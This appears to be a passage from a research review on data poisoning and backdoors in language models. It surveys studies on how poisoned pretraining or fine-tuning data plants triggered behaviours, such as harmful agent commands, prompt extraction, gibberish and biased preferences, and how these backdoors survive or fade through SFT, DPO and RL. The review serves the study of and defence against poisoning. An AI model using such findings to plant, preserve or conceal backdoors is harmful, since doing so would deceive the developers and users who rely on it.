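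The studies differ in more than the trigger, however. Souly and colleagues planted conspicuous behaviour with explicit examples, while the preference in *Phantom Transfer* comes from faint patterns spread over thousands of answers. The number of such answers may matter less once a dataset contains 2,000 of them. The main comparison in *Phantom Transfer* also covers only a doubling of the data, while the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues cover a hundredfold range.

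Draganov and colleagues made a triggered version, in which mentions of one subject activated a preference for another. They used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, and don't report a test that varied the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the data. If the explanation is right, adding a rare trigger to the same kind of preference should make the number of poisoned examples matter more.

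Other untriggered poison also has a larger effect as its share rises. *Layer of Truth* (2025) taught models false facts during continued pretraining, and a higher share of poison made them choose more of the false answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), comments favouring one of two options made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. A 65-million-parameter model chose the favoured option 3 percentage points more often than a clean model at the lowest share and 19 points more often at the highest. A higher share of the same dataset also means more poisoned text, so these results agree with *Phantom Transfer* but don't separate the effect of the count from that of the share.

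### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clean text can help a model learn what the trigger means, whereas under the original hypothesis it is neutral because it lacks the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the same user name, which served as the trigger. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German.

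The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, with other names or no name in the requests. The model now answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger name appeared, and never when it didn't. Training on poisoned lists alone, even 20 times as many, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned data always combine the trigger name with the task of continuing a list. These data don't show which of the two goes with German, and training favours linking it to the task. Clean lists include the same task without German, so the model links German to the trigger name instead. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent at 0% and 100%. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned lists predicts this pattern on its own.

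Clarke and colleagues found the effect in images as well as in hidden signals in numbers. They trained a small image classifier on 500 wrongly labelled digits with a white patch in the corner. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

This may explain why additional clean data made so little difference to Souly and colleagues. Their harmful-request sets paired poisoned requests with refusals of untriggered ones, and their language-switching sets for GPT-3.5 Turbo mixed German answers to triggered questions with English answers to ordinary ones. Both kinds of set therefore already showed the model how to respond with and without the trigger. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, clean examples also helped limit the behaviour to triggered inputs. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully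 backdoored models also showed the behaviour without the trigger.

In all these mixtures, the model trained on the clean examples while it learned the backdoor. If it trained on them only beforehand, it might still use the contrast between clean and poisoned examples, or it might become harder to poison, as Llama did after training on harmless instructions. Training Qwen3-8B on the 100,000 clean lists first and then on the 5,000 poisoned ones, at a constant learning rate, would show which of these happens.

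## Clean training after poisoned pretraining

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive the training that follows. Billions of tokens of clean text may come after the poisoned documents, and the model then goes through several more training stages, usually on selected data that a poisoner can't reach. These stages can weaken the backdoor, but they can also be when it first affects the model's behavior, because a pretrained model may not yet be able to act on what it has learned.

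### The stages after pretraining

A pretrained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant or agent, trainers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on requests paired with good responses. The loss for each token is still −ln p, but trainers generally compute it only on the response tokens.

Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the version in the studies below, minimises

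−ln σ(β[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here a is the better response and b is the worse one. The model now gives a the probability π(a), and before this stage it gave a the probability π₀(a). The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and a program scores them, for example by checking whether a command did what the task asked. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

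A trainer who doesn't know about a backdoor has no examples with its trigger, so none of these stages corrects the backdoor directly. RL can penalise only what the model does during training, and a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger.

The stages also differ greatly in size. In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, SFT took about 11,000 gradient steps, judging by the dataset and batch sizes. DPO took about 220, with a peak learning rate one fortieth as high, so a backdoor that survives this DPO stage unchanged hasn't withstood much training. RL used only 200 different tasks.

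### How clean text can erode a backdoor

Clean training can still change a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean gradient step by

L_b(w − ηg) ≈ L_b(w) − η g_b · g

L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably shows the planted behaviour after the trigger. The gradient on clean data is g, and the gradient of the backdoor loss is g_b. A clean step strengthens the backdoor if their dot product is positive, meaning they point in similar directions, and weakens it if the product is negative. The product was negative for all three models that Zhan and colleagues had backdoored by ordinary fine-tuning, but the approximation covers only one small step and can't be used to predict the outcome of thousands.

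The earlier calculation with a trigger shows roughly how such steps add up. Suppose about 1,500 clean texts have raised the style weight to 5, and the poisoner has then lowered the trigger weight to −7.2. The model now attributes a triggered text by the activist to the columnist with 90% confidence. If all the training data are clean from then on, the trigger weight stays the same, but the style weight keeps rising and counteracts it. With the same step size of 0.1, the model's confidence in the columnist falls to 50% after about 12,000 clean texts and to 10% after another 107,000.

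The backdoor fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because the style weight grows with the logarithm of the amount of clean text. A trainer who knew the trigger could reduce it from 90% to 10% with about 66 triggered texts under the right name.

### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of whether poison from pretraining survives in a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and was inserted at random positions. They then used SFT and DPO on clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe.

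| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish (denial of service) | yes | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered responses |
| Repeating a possibly confidential prompt (context extraction) | yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | yes | No consistent rise in unsafe responses |
| Favouring a product or a false answer (belief manipulation) | no | Survived as a consistent bias |

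"Survived" here means a measurable difference from an unpoisoned model. For most behaviours, Zhang and colleagues had only a few sample responses from before SFT, not success rates. The study therefore shows what remained after clean training, but not how much the training removed.

Jailbreaking may have failed for at least two reasons. First, a pretrained model tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway, so the trigger makes little difference when the model first learns it. Second, safety training teaches the model to refuse such requests, which is the opposite of the planted behaviour. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to stop producing gibberish after a strange string, since the problem doesn't normally arise.

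The models may also have been too weak to learn the intended behavior. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often gave incoherent answers, so the trigger still had some effect after safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have learned to give a coherent harmful answer. They contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived safety training. But that team had planted its backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models.

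Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poison rate for the gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps. Results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived SFT and DPO at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens.

An important limitation is that the models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full training run for this family. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. A full run at the same poison rate would add clean and poisoned text in the same proportion, so it isn't obvious which way the results would change. All sizes were also trained on the same amount of text, which gave the smallest model about 165 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. Differences between sizes may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly each model was trained.

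In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated part of this work as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They trained their main model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They planted the context-extraction backdoor with 0.1% poison and the gibberish backdoor with 0.01%, each with its own trigger, and both worked. Context extraction also worked in a model with only 179 million parameters.

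However, they tested the models straight after pretraining, without any safety training. Their results confirm that this much poison can plant each backdoor, even alongside the other, but don't show whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning.

### How quickly backdoors fade

In their Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues trained on poisoned data until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed poisoned and clean examples, although the success rates had been almost equal when the poisoning stopped. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The success rate when poisoning stops is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

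In another run, they poisoned the checkpoint from batch 142,000 with five batches, then trained it on clean text to the end of the original schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In such a decline, the rate might fall 10 points in the first 100 steps and another 10 in the next 900. The measured decline has the same shape as the one in the two-weight calculation, but the run covered only about a thousand steps, at the schedule's lowest learning rates. Larger updates earlier in pretraining might erode a backdoor faster.

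Clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor more completely in an experiment by Souly and colleagues. They put the poisoned requests at the start of Llama's fine-tuning data, and training on 100,000 harmless instructions afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples there had been.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour needed far fewer examples. Since the backdoor made models answer in German, Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training with German questions and English answers, again without the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, though even 1,000 didn't remove the backdoor entirely. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 other examples.

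The trainer in this test doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to know which behaviour to train against. This is easy for harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse anyway, but much harder for a behaviour nobody has thought of. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result may also be a favourable case for the trainer. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights, so the backdoor may have been shallow. They have not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training.

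Other information from pretraining fades too. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted whole batches of ordinary text at different points in training and tracked the model's loss on them. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then rose back to the level of a model that had never seen the batch.

Test questions inserted with their answers early in the training run still had a measurable effect on the model after about 150 billion further tokens if they appeared 144 times, but not if they appeared 12 or 36 times. A backdoor is more like the heavily repeated questions than a single batch of text, because hundreds or more poisoned documents all teach the same rule.

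### An agent backdoor stage by stage

Hu and colleagues also measured their agent backdoor after each stage of training: pretraining with 0.1% poison, then clean SFT, DPO and RL. The agent works by writing computer commands. The planted behaviour is a harmful command, and the trigger is either a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text or one that a user's request might naturally contain.

The tables give the share of triggered requests for which a model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. The columns show the number of parameters.

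| Rare trigger, after | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, trigger at a random position in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.4% (0.1–1.0) | 1.1% (0.2–2.9) | 0.4% (0.2–0.7) | 1.1% (0.2–2.6) |
| SFT | 3.1% (0.0–6.6) | 6.8% (0.4–16.0) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) | 16.2% (3.9–26.0) |
| DPO | 3.9% (0.0–8.4) | 6.9% (0.3–16.5) | 13.8% (6.9–24.2) | 16.4% (3.2–26.6) |
| RL | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 12.5% (1.9–22.4) |

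| Ordinary trigger, after | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0% (3.0–11.7) | 2.9% (1.8–4.8) | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) |
| SFT | 14.2% (0.2–26.7) | 55.9% (29.2–86.8) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) |
| DPO | 15.4% (0.3–29.3) | 56.0% (29.6–85.4) | 91.3% (82.5–97.1) |
| RL | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |

In every column, the average rose during SFT, barely moved during DPO, and changed by only a few points during RL. By the end, it was higher in larger models. These averages are rough because each covers only three runs, and the runs varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, one 1.7-billion-parameter model ended at 24% and another at 84%.

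The rise from 1.1% to 16.2% is for 32 attempts per request. The rate for a single attempt rises from nearly zero to 3.3%. If every request had a 3.3% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed on more than half of the requests, so the backdoor must work fairly often on a small group of requests and almost never on the rest.

These figures are for the more successful of two kinds of poisoned document. The other kind, example conversations like those Zhang and colleagues used, mostly failed. Its highest average after RL was 3.2%, for the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Such conversations had planted a lasting gibberish backdoor, so the planted behaviour seems to matter as well as the format. About half of the SFT examples taught the agent to write correct commands, which may have overwritten a planted response more directly than general chat data would overwrite gibberish.

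Lower poison rates left little of the backdoor. In single runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the backdoor's final rate was 20.0% at the full 0.1% poison rate, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. With 250 documents, no model tested ended up with a working backdoor, although the same number had been enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

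However, the result of a single run can be misleading. One 1.7-billion-parameter model, with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens, ended at 20.8%. That is more than twice the highest result from the three models of the same size that had about ten times as much poison in 100 billion tokens.

### Whether the backdoor grew or only became visible

The SFT data were clean, and models without poisoned pretraining never produced the harmful command, even with the trigger. The poisoned models must therefore have learned the link between trigger and command before SFT.

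The rates after pretraining were most likely low because the requests came in a chat format that the models first learned during SFT. Before then, they scored about zero even on ordinary command-writing tasks. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' pretrained models already repeated prompts and favoured the planted product in chat formats that had appeared in the poison, although the researchers printed only a few examples.

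The runs with the ordinary trigger support this explanation but complicate it. Of the three largest models, one already produced the command for 85% of requests after pretraining, so a model doesn't always need SFT to show the backdoor. The other two did so for only 1.3% and about 4% of requests, but after SFT all three were between 84% and 98%. The underlying difference between the three was evidently much smaller than it appeared from their scores before SFT.

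SFT might still have strengthened the backdoor. It made the models much more likely to answer any request with a command, which could have made the planted command more likely too. Success rates alone can't distinguish this effect from the models learning the format. It would help to measure the probability each pretrained model assigned to the planted command in a format it had already learned, and how that probability changed during SFT.

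Not every backdoor became more effective after SFT. All three runs of the smallest models with the ordinary trigger were at 3% or more after pretraining, but one fell to 0.2% after SFT. So clean fine-tuning can reveal a backdoor and weaken it at the same time, and the tables show only the net result.

Zhan and colleagues studied models in which a backdoor was already fully visible. They fine-tuned three models for programming agents to produce a harmful command after a trigger, continuing until the command appeared in 100 out of 100 tests. They then trained the models on clean tasks.

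| Parameters | Before clean training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Here SFT could only reduce the rate, and it did so sharply. The contrast fits the view that the rise in the agent study came largely from learning the format. But the backdoors in the two studies came from different stages of training, and a backdoor from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned throughout pretraining.

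In both studies, most of the poisoning's effect that survived SFT also survived RL. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL. That is six more responses in 100 tests, and they have no explanation for the increase.

### Early poison and late poison

Poison placed late in training is followed by less clean text, but by then the weights have already learned a lot and the learning rate is often close to zero. The Llama runs with different orderings showed that either condition can make a small dose fail. Poison placed early avoids the low learning rate, but its effect has to persist through the clean text that follows.

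Zhang and colleagues scattered poison throughout pretraining, as did Hu and colleagues, so their models were trained on new poisoned documents until shortly before SFT. The backdoors survived the later stages, but neither study tested early poison in this strict sense, with a long stretch of clean pretraining after it. The clean Pythia runs come closer, as does Nightshade's test of an image generator that remained corrupted after training on 200,000 clean pairs, but all of them are short compared with a full pretraining run.

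In a different experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint random noise to the model's internal representation of some training texts and later tested whether they could detect its influence on the finished model. Noise added later in training was easier to detect. They take this as evidence that late data have a disproportionate influence, even though their learning rate fell to zero over the last tenth of the run.

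Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and SFT, with a larger share of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and say its effect on poison is unknown. Poison from pretraining would have to survive this extra round of clean training. Poison added during the stage would have less clean training to survive, but the learning rate might be falling when the model trains on it.

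Clean training can also make early poison harder to notice. Souly and colleagues found that during clean training, the Pythia models soon almost stopped switching to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, while their response to the real trigger faded slowly. The backdoor weakened somewhat, but a trainer was less likely to set it off by accident and notice it.
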